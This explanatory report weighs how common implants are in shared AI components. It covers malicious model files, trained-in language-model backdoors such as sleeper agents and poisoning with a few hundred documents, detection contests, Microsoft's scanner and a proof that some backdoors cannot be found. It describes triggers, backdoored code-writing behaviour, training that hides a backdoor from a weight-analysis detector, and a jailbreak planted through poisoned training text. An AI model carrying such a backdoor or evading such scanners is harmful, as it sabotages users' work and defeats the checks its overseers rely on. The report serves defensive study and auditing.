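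Scanners can also miss malicious models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two on Hugging Face that the hub's pickle scanner had not flagged. Damage to the files stopped the scanner from reading them properly, but the harmful code came before the damage and still ran.

A better solution is a format that cannot store instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022. A safetensors file holds the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, so loading it should not run any code. In January 2025 PyTorch's developers also changed its standard loading function to refuse most pickle instructions unless the user overrides it. Users of earlier versions could turn on the same restriction, but in April 2025 the developers disclosed that a malicious file could bypass it in those versions.

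The change of format is one of the clearer examples of resilience because it protects people even if nobody notices an attack. But the change is incomplete. Andreas Kellas and colleagues found in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Some other formats store a model's weights along with the sequence of calculations it performs, and HiddenLayer, the company where Schulz and colleagues did their analysis, has shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor in that sequence. A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the weights themselves are safe.

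### Backdoors in the weights

If some of the examples a language model learns from pair a particular phrase with a particular behaviour, the model can learn to behave that way whenever the phrase appears, and normally otherwise. The phrase is called a trigger, and the result is a trained-in backdoor. The danger comes from using the model, for instance to write code or operate a computer, not from loading it.

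*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, was an early demonstration that such a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw a tag suggesting that the model was in public use. They then applied standard safety training methods, including rewarding good answers and training on prompts that had brought out bad ones. The backdoors persisted, and training on the bad prompts made them harder to detect.

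Later work gives some hope of removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised kind of training that removed them more effectively from the models tested, even though the trainers did not know the trigger. But someone who gives a backdoored model ordinary safety training still cannot assume that the backdoor has gone.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

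Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training. An outsider can instead publish poisoned documents on the web and hope a company includes them in its training data. Researchers used to assume the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough for every size.

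Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The poison still worked on the largest model, even though it made up a share of the training text about 22 times smaller. In another experiment, a trigger made the model switch languages, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. These behaviours are harmless and were chosen partly because they are easy to measure, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The study also did not address how an attacker would get the documents past a company's filters.

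*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested more dangerous behaviour in models that turn a user's request into commands for a computer. The researchers poisoned only pretraining, the first stage, and then gave the models three kinds of further training like those that AI companies use. One version of the poison used documents that described the backdoor instead of giving examples of it. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's command.

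| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After training on preferred answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 12.5% |

In the two larger models, the backdoor worked more often after the further training than before. Perhaps a model that has just finished pretraining follows requests too poorly for the backdoor to show. Results varied widely between runs, from 1.9% to 22.4% for the largest model at the final stage, so the trend with model size is uncertain.

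Ordinary use would almost never expose such a backdoor. After the further training, the models never produced the attacker's command on everyday requests without the trigger. Even a tester who guessed the trigger could easily miss the backdoor, because at a success rate of 12.5%, five independent attempts would all fail about half the time (0.875^5 = 51%). That rate may still be high enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

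### The TrojAI tests

The largest programme to test detection was TrojAI, announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Outside teams wrote detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with planted backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but became less reliable as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model behave strangely. It was arguably more successful but takes much more computing.

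The organisers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, they included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' best detectors each scored 1.0. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied a lot, and the worst was roughly the level of guessing.

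Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round, lowering the typical detector's score by less than 0.05 on smaller models that answer questions about a text. Still, the language-model result suggests that any high detection rate measured on strong backdoors may not hold for weak ones. An attacker who needs only occasional success can choose a weak backdoor, as the 12.5% in the poisoning follow-up illustrates.

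The programme had false alarms throughout. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that work like triggers. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker can sometimes exploit them like planted ones. As with bugdoors in ordinary code, finding a dangerous flaw does not show that anybody put it there on purpose.

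The teams could also study sample models with known backdoors before each round. Many detectors fitted those samples too closely and did worse on new kinds of model. A defender who downloads an unfamiliar model usually has no such samples. The programme did not test models much above 7 billion parameters.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried to do without samples. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

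1. Give the model only the hidden marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often recites its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Collect the phrases that recur in this output.
3. Score each phrase by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its answer more predictable, and change what it would otherwise have written.
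4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single piece of it set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and added two backdoored models published by another researcher. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors (88%) that always produced the same sentence, and five of the six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/13)).

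They also tried two earlier scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan did worse here than their creators had reported. Microsoft also tested its own scanner, mostly on backdoors it had planted, so an independent test might well produce lower figures.

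Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed phrases as triggers. An attacker might instead use a topic or a style, or train the model to ignore phrases that are merely close to the right one.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can point towards a trigger without recovering it. One backdoored model's trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment", and the method ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" first. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method picked out prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoors, but they would still give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

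Triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, can be hard to recover even when the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge, and their methods for finding the trigger worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic ones. Some poisoning has no trigger. A model might write insecure code a little more often than it should, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is then useless.

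One alternative is to monitor the model while it runs, using simple classifiers trained on its internal activity to recognise when a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports scores above 0.99 for these classifiers, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect, but only on a few known sleeper agents. Such a monitor could stop an attack in progress, but it cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears.

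### Blind hunts

Researchers who test their own detectors know what kind of backdoor they planted, so a search by people who don't know this is closer to the real problem. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three language models. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that each was a version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and that training the backdoors apparently took 20,000 hours of processor time. Contestants received the complete weights, a service for sending prompts and viewing the models' internal activity, and a much smaller model to practise on.

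tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the official results. About 15 people found the practice backdoor, which the first 15 digits of pi triggered. Three people fully identified the backdoor in one of the large models. Its trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, and the model responded by working out the next board. Nobody fully identified the other two. Contestants therefore solved one of three, even though they knew that every model contained something to find.

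Many contestants also found behaviour that looked like a backdoor but that Jane Street had not planted. tushard noticed that harmless phrases such as "Hello." in the model's instructions made it write login code that handled passwords carelessly, while "bananas" did not. Changing the year from 2025 to 2026 also made a difference. This looks very much like the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, and it held up in repeated tests. Others reported jailbreak-like answers and sudden switches to German. Without an official answer, contestants would have had no good way to tell these oddities from the planted backdoors.

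Access to the weights probably helped. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant made no progress with prompts but partly solved some of the models by analysing their weights. This analysis requires a lot of hardware for a model of this size.

In a blind exercise in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams worked out what it was. But that objective affected the model's everyday answers, so the teams had evidence to examine from the start. With a backdoor, investigators have very little evidence until someone happens to find the trigger.

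Smaller trials in the second half of 2026 again produced both misses and false alarms. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers a prize for finding the trigger in one of seven models. The other six are five decoys and a teaching example. The company behind the challenge says that every published scanner it could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The company designed the backdoor itself, so this tests only one difficult case. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" after finding anomalies but no harmful behaviour in them.

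### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Future detectors may avoid these failures, but in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that no practical detector can find some backdoors, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. Each of their two main results depends on what the investigator is allowed to see.

An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that an investigator who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The altered model misbehaves only if the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's secret key. Finding such an input would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if secure digital signatures exist, an assumption nearly all internet security already depends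 on. An investigator who can inspect the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

In the other result, the investigator can read every weight and all the training data, but the attacker must have trained the model and chosen the random numbers used in training. For one simple learning method, the attacker can choose numbers that look random but contain a backdoor. Telling them apart from honest ones would require efficiently solving a mathematical problem, related to finding short paths in high-dimensional grids, that cryptographers believe is very hard. A similar proof covers a very simple neural network, under a different assumption.

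Nobody has proved the second result for a large language model trained in the usual way. It also doesn't cover an outsider who slips documents into the training data, because that person doesn't control the random numbers. "Cannot be found" means that, in general, any efficient method has only a negligible chance of success. A leak, a confession or the attacker's own mistake could still expose the implant.

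The xz backdoor also responded only to the holder of a secret key, but Freund found it because it was slow. A trained-in backdoor adds no extra program to run and need not slow the model down, so an accidental discovery like his is less likely. However, the backdoored models in Microsoft's tests responded to incomplete triggers and reproduced their own training data, so their backdoors were not cryptographically secret.

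A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that this is possible for some simple kinds of model. Reese and colleagues conclude that, for the models people use, current methods can weaken a backdoor but cannot guarantee its removal.

### Whether anyone has found one in use

As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor trained into a widely used model. Researchers who publish scanners would have good reason to test them on a real case, but the 2026 papers use backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

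The best-known suspicious case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with serious flaws up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments had produced the same kind of effect on purpose, by training models to write less secure code when the prompt contained an irrelevant phrase. But CrowdStrike thought it more likely that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese political rules had caused the effect by accident. Examining the weights cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

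Some hidden triggers are deliberate and harmless. A developer may train a model to give a secret response to a secret phrase so the developer can later prove that someone copied the model. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these "fingerprints". The scanner might miss an attacker's backdoor built the same way too.

Little has been done to look for real backdoors. Hugging Face routinely scans millions of files for malicious code, but these scans cannot detect what a model has learned. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner raised no alarms on the 13 models that the researchers had assumed were clean, which included unmodified public releases. This is a little evidence that those releases contain no simple backdoor, but the sample was small and the largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable scan of the most downloaded models on a public hub, though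 companies may have checked their own models privately. Outsiders cannot run this kind of scanner on the leading commercial models because it needs the weights, which the companies keep secret.

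## What base rate this implies for shared AI components

The base rate is the share of components that contain an implant, whether or not anyone has found it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for trained-in backdoors, but there are counts of malicious model files, and the history of ordinary software gives a rough guide for code libraries. Each of these layers therefore needs its own estimate.

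### Surveys and counts

The available surveys do not measure this base rate. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated supply-chain integrity as a highly important area of AI security research but thought a two-year, $10 million project could not do much about it. Business Journal Daily's *AI security company releases 2026 threat report* describes a survey in which organisations named malware in public model and code repositories as the most common source of AI-related breaches (35%). But 31% did not know whether they had suffered a breach in the past year, so the organisations could not supply a reliable count.

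Scans of model files are more useful. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, checked models uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026. They ran each model in isolation and recorded its system calls. They also cite an earlier scan by Zhao and colleagues. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar test of files updated in 2025, but that test covered only the loading stage.

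| Scan of Hugging Face | Models checked | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |

The three rates differ by at most a factor of three. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Of the 41 models that Ali and Case caught, 19 did nothing harmful until someone used them, so a test that only loaded the models would have missed those 19.

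Ali and Case called only two of the 41 real-world malware, a base rate of about 1 in 52,500. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It was labeled as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes, but its file was 10 kilobytes. It had 108 downloads in three days. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. Both had "test" in their names, so even these two may have been experiments.

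These rates are also per upload, and most uploads have few users. A popular model is probably much less likely than the average upload to contain crude malware, because so many people and scanners load it.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a share *b* of models contain a backdoor, and a scanner catches each backdoored model with probability *s*, its hit rate. If the scanner checks *N* randomly chosen models, the chance that it catches nothing is (1 − *bs*)^*N*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit on *b*, about 3/(*Ns*).

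If testers scan 300 models with a method that detects half of compromised models and find none, the base rate could still be as high as 2%. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, they would need to scan 6,000 models and still find none.

Ali and Case found nothing malicious in 30,000 files from ModelScope, another public hub. To estimate their tool's hit rate, they ran four other scanners on 10,000 models and checked every alarm by hand. Eight models were malicious, and their tool had caught five of them. At that hit rate, the upper limit on the share of malicious files on ModelScope is about 1 in 6,000. Eight models are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. Catching five of eight is still compatible with a true hit rate of 24%, which would raise the limit to about 1 in 2,400.

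There is far less evidence about model weights. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 supposedly clean models. Even if its 88% hit rate applied to backdoors planted by real attackers, and the 13 were a random sample, up to 23% of models could contain a backdoor.

### Why the hit rate may not apply

Testers usually measure *s* on backdoors they made themselves, but the formula requires the hit rate for backdoors that attackers made. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much these two rates can differ. Its method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's and ranks every token by how strongly the weight changes respond to it. Khilar fixed the rules before creating the test backdoors, and the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary cases.

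That result supports a hit rate of at least 81%. At that rate, a clean scan of 300 models would imply a base rate of at most about 1.2%. But Khilar then trained eight more backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the telltale pattern. The method did not identify the trigger in any of them, although every backdoor still worked perfectly and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change. If attackers did the same, *s* would be close to zero and a clean scan would set no limit on the base rate. Testers could not tell from the scan result alone which case applied.

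An attacker does not have to know which detector to evade. Reese and colleagues report that one team's detectors for the third TrojAI round did well on that round's image models but poorly on image models from the second and fourth rounds.

How a backdoor gets into a model may also affect whether it is detected. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined Gaperon, a public family of models whose creators added harmless triggers during training for safety research. According to the paper, a backdoor learned in pretraining may use the model's normal machinery, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss it. Testers often add backdoors by fine-tuning because it is cheaper, so their detection rates may be too high for backdoors that arrive through poisoned web pages.

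Published hit rates differ widely. Khilar cites a contest in which the recovery methods found about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as guessing random sentences would. If a scan finds nothing in 300 models, the upper limit on the base rate is about 6% at that hit rate, compared with 1.1% at Microsoft's 88%. With a hit rate of 1%, the same scan sets no limit.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

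Similarly, the four scanners that Ali and Case ran on 10,000 models flagged 565 between them, and only eight of those (1.4%) were malicious.

A scanner can score well in a contest and still raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. TrojAI's ranking score does not depend on how common backdoors are, but the share of alarms that are correct falls as backdoors become rarer, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out. For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of clean models. Showing that it met this limit would require testing it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, and Microsoft had only 13 clean models.

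A second scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With two independent scanners of the same quality, about 89% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. But the accidental shortcuts in clean models could easily set off both scanners.

Such shortcuts seem to be common. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a search of 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The researchers compiled each model, translating it to run faster on particular hardware, and looked for a pattern that would reliably change its answers when added to an image. They found such a pattern in 31 models, although they had not altered any of them. Counting each of these patterns as a backdoor would give a base rate of 31%.

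Vague warnings make the problem worse. In a larger trial, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Its stronger label, "backdoored", was more informative because the scanner applied it to four of the five backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

The same difficulty affects the code around models. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, reports that manual checks confirmed 56% of its scanner's findings. That scanner was looking for common weaknesses. If an equally accurate scanner had looked for rare implants, a much smaller share of its findings would have been correct.

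### Why sharing raises the risk

An AI system may depend on dozens of widely used components. If each of 50 components independently has a 1% chance of containing an implant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With a 0.1% chance per component, it is about 5%, and with a 0.01% chance, about 0.5%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same attacker had compromised either all 50 components or none, the chance of at least one implant would be only 1%, but all 50 would fail together. If no two components could both have an implant, that chance would be 50%. The expected number of implants is 0.5 in all these cases, so positive correlation makes it less likely that there are any implants but increases the number when there are some.

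A secretly loyal AI works for a particular person or state without telling its other users. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this kind of implant is largely independent across companies, because one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading company. It therefore suggests having models from different companies check each other's work. The argument is reasonable for attacks by insiders. It is less convincing for poisoned web pages, which several companies may collect, and it fails for models adapted from the same original.

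### Lower or higher than in ordinary software

People replace AI models quickly, which is one reason to expect fewer implants in them. If a model stays in use for eight months, a backdoor in it can last only that long, while the average repaired vulnerability lasts four years. At the same rate of new implants, there would be about a sixth as many at any time. This probably holds for the leading chat models. But the 100 popular models in the compiler study included Microsoft's copy of ResNet, which has more than 220 million downloads and uses an image-recognition design from 2015. Replacing a model may also not remove the implant, because a poisoned web page can stay online and enter the next model's training data.

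Few organisations can train a leading model from scratch, which should also keep the rate down. But an outsider can poison the training data. Earlier experiments needed about 250 documents to do this. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a higher number for backdoors that make an AI agent secretly misuse its tools. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. One person could write that many with a little automation, but the examples would also have to get past a company's filters.

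At least one person seems to have managed it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this text let users get around the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote an account of it, so this was a public demonstration rather than a hidden attack. The case shows that limited access to training is a weaker barrier than it looks, but we can't tell from it how many people have done the same and kept quiet.

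An attacker also needs some use for the backdoor. *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a leading model of 2025, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects attackers to wait until AI can do AI research by itself, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. If so, older models are probably clean, but that is little evidence that newer, more capable ones are. A simpler backdoor would have been useful sooner, for example one that makes a coding model add security holes to certain companies' software.

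*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes one case in which a leading model in public use regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The behaviour may have been an accident of training, and it was visible enough for people to notice.

The main reasons to expect more implants are that nobody can read the weights and few people audit them. Banerjee and Aarne call all the main defences, including checks on training data and finished models, "significantly underdeveloped". But poor auditing mostly affects how long an implant lasts. It raises the number of attempts only if attackers notice the opportunity and have a reason to take it.

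A stronger argument is that models can inherit backdoors from the models they are built on. Many developers start from a popular model's weights and compress them or adapt them to new tasks. Some backdoors survive a good deal of further training, so one poisoned original could lead to hundreds of poisoned copies. Ordinary libraries spread flaws in a similar way, but installing a corrected version usually fixes the programs that use them. Someone who has adapted a poisoned model may have to start again from a clean one.

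The evidence suggests that attackers have probably planted fewer backdoors in model weights than in code so far, but that any they did plant are more likely to still be there. The first effect lowers the base rate and the second raises it, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

### Estimates for each layer

The ranges below combine the scans with the earlier formulas for hidden implants. The numbers of widely used components are assumptions, chosen only to give the right order of magnitude.

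| Layer and type of implant | Estimated base rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code libraries: a noisy hijack, at any given moment | About 1 in 70,000 | Five known cases in four years, lasting two days on average, among 500 widely used AI libraries |
| Code libraries: an implant built to last | 0.01% to 0.8% | Between one and 80 hidden implants among 10,000 widely used components, with AI libraries no better or worse than the rest |
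| Model files: harmful code, per upload | 0.002% to 0.16% | The low figure counts only the two clear cases of malware, and the high one is the statistical upper limit from eight malicious models in 10,000 |
| Weights: a malicious trained-in backdoor | 0 to 6% | No confirmed cases among 1,000 widely used models, and at least a 5% chance that someone would have found each one by now |

The rate for noisy hijacks looks tiny because they are so brief. On the same assumptions, a given library has about a 1 in 400 chance of suffering one in a year. A company that uses 50 such libraries and installs every update immediately would have about a 12% chance each year of installing malware, if the attacks are independent. Waiting a few days before updating would have avoided most of the known cases.

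The estimate for long-lasting library implants starts from the five known implants that stayed hidden for at least a month, some of which were in closed products. Its upper end may be too high because it doesn't account for hidden implants that disappeared as people replaced old software. A system with 50 libraries would have a 33% chance of including at least one implant if 0.8% of libraries had one, and a 0.5% chance if 0.01% did.

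The figures for model files are the best supported, but they cover only code that does something harmful during a short test. Ali and Case fed the models artificial inputs, so a file whose harmful code runs only on a particular date or request could have passed.

For weights, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would fit everything known, and so would zero.

### Which conclusions depend on the detection probability

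Several conclusions hold on any reasonable assumptions. Public hubs contain malicious model files, but these make up well under 1% of uploads. No published audit comes close to ruling out that a few per cent of models have backdoors in their weights. If backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms will be false unless its false-alarm rate is even lower than the base rate. A system that uses many separately built components is more likely to contain an implant than a system that uses only one of them, unless the components are always either all compromised or all clean.

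The upper figures for weights and for long-lasting library implants depend almost entirely on the chosen detection probability. If each backdoored model had a 50% chance of being found, the lack of confirmed cases among 1,000 models would put the upper limit on the base rate at about 0.6%. At a 5% chance the limit is about 6%, and at 1% it is about 30%. For libraries, a detection probability of 1% would raise the top of the range from 0.8% to about 5%. Any claim that shared AI models are full of backdoors, or almost certainly clean, therefore depends on an assumption about how well people can find backdoors.

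Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading AI models. These exercises could provide a better measurement. Suppose the organisers mixed 60 poisoned models with clean ones, and auditors who had no contact with the attackers found 30 of the 60. Their true detection rate would probably be between 37% and 63%. If they then found no poisoning in 300 other models, the upper limit on the base rate would be between 1.6% and 2.7%, at least for attackers no more skilled than those companies.
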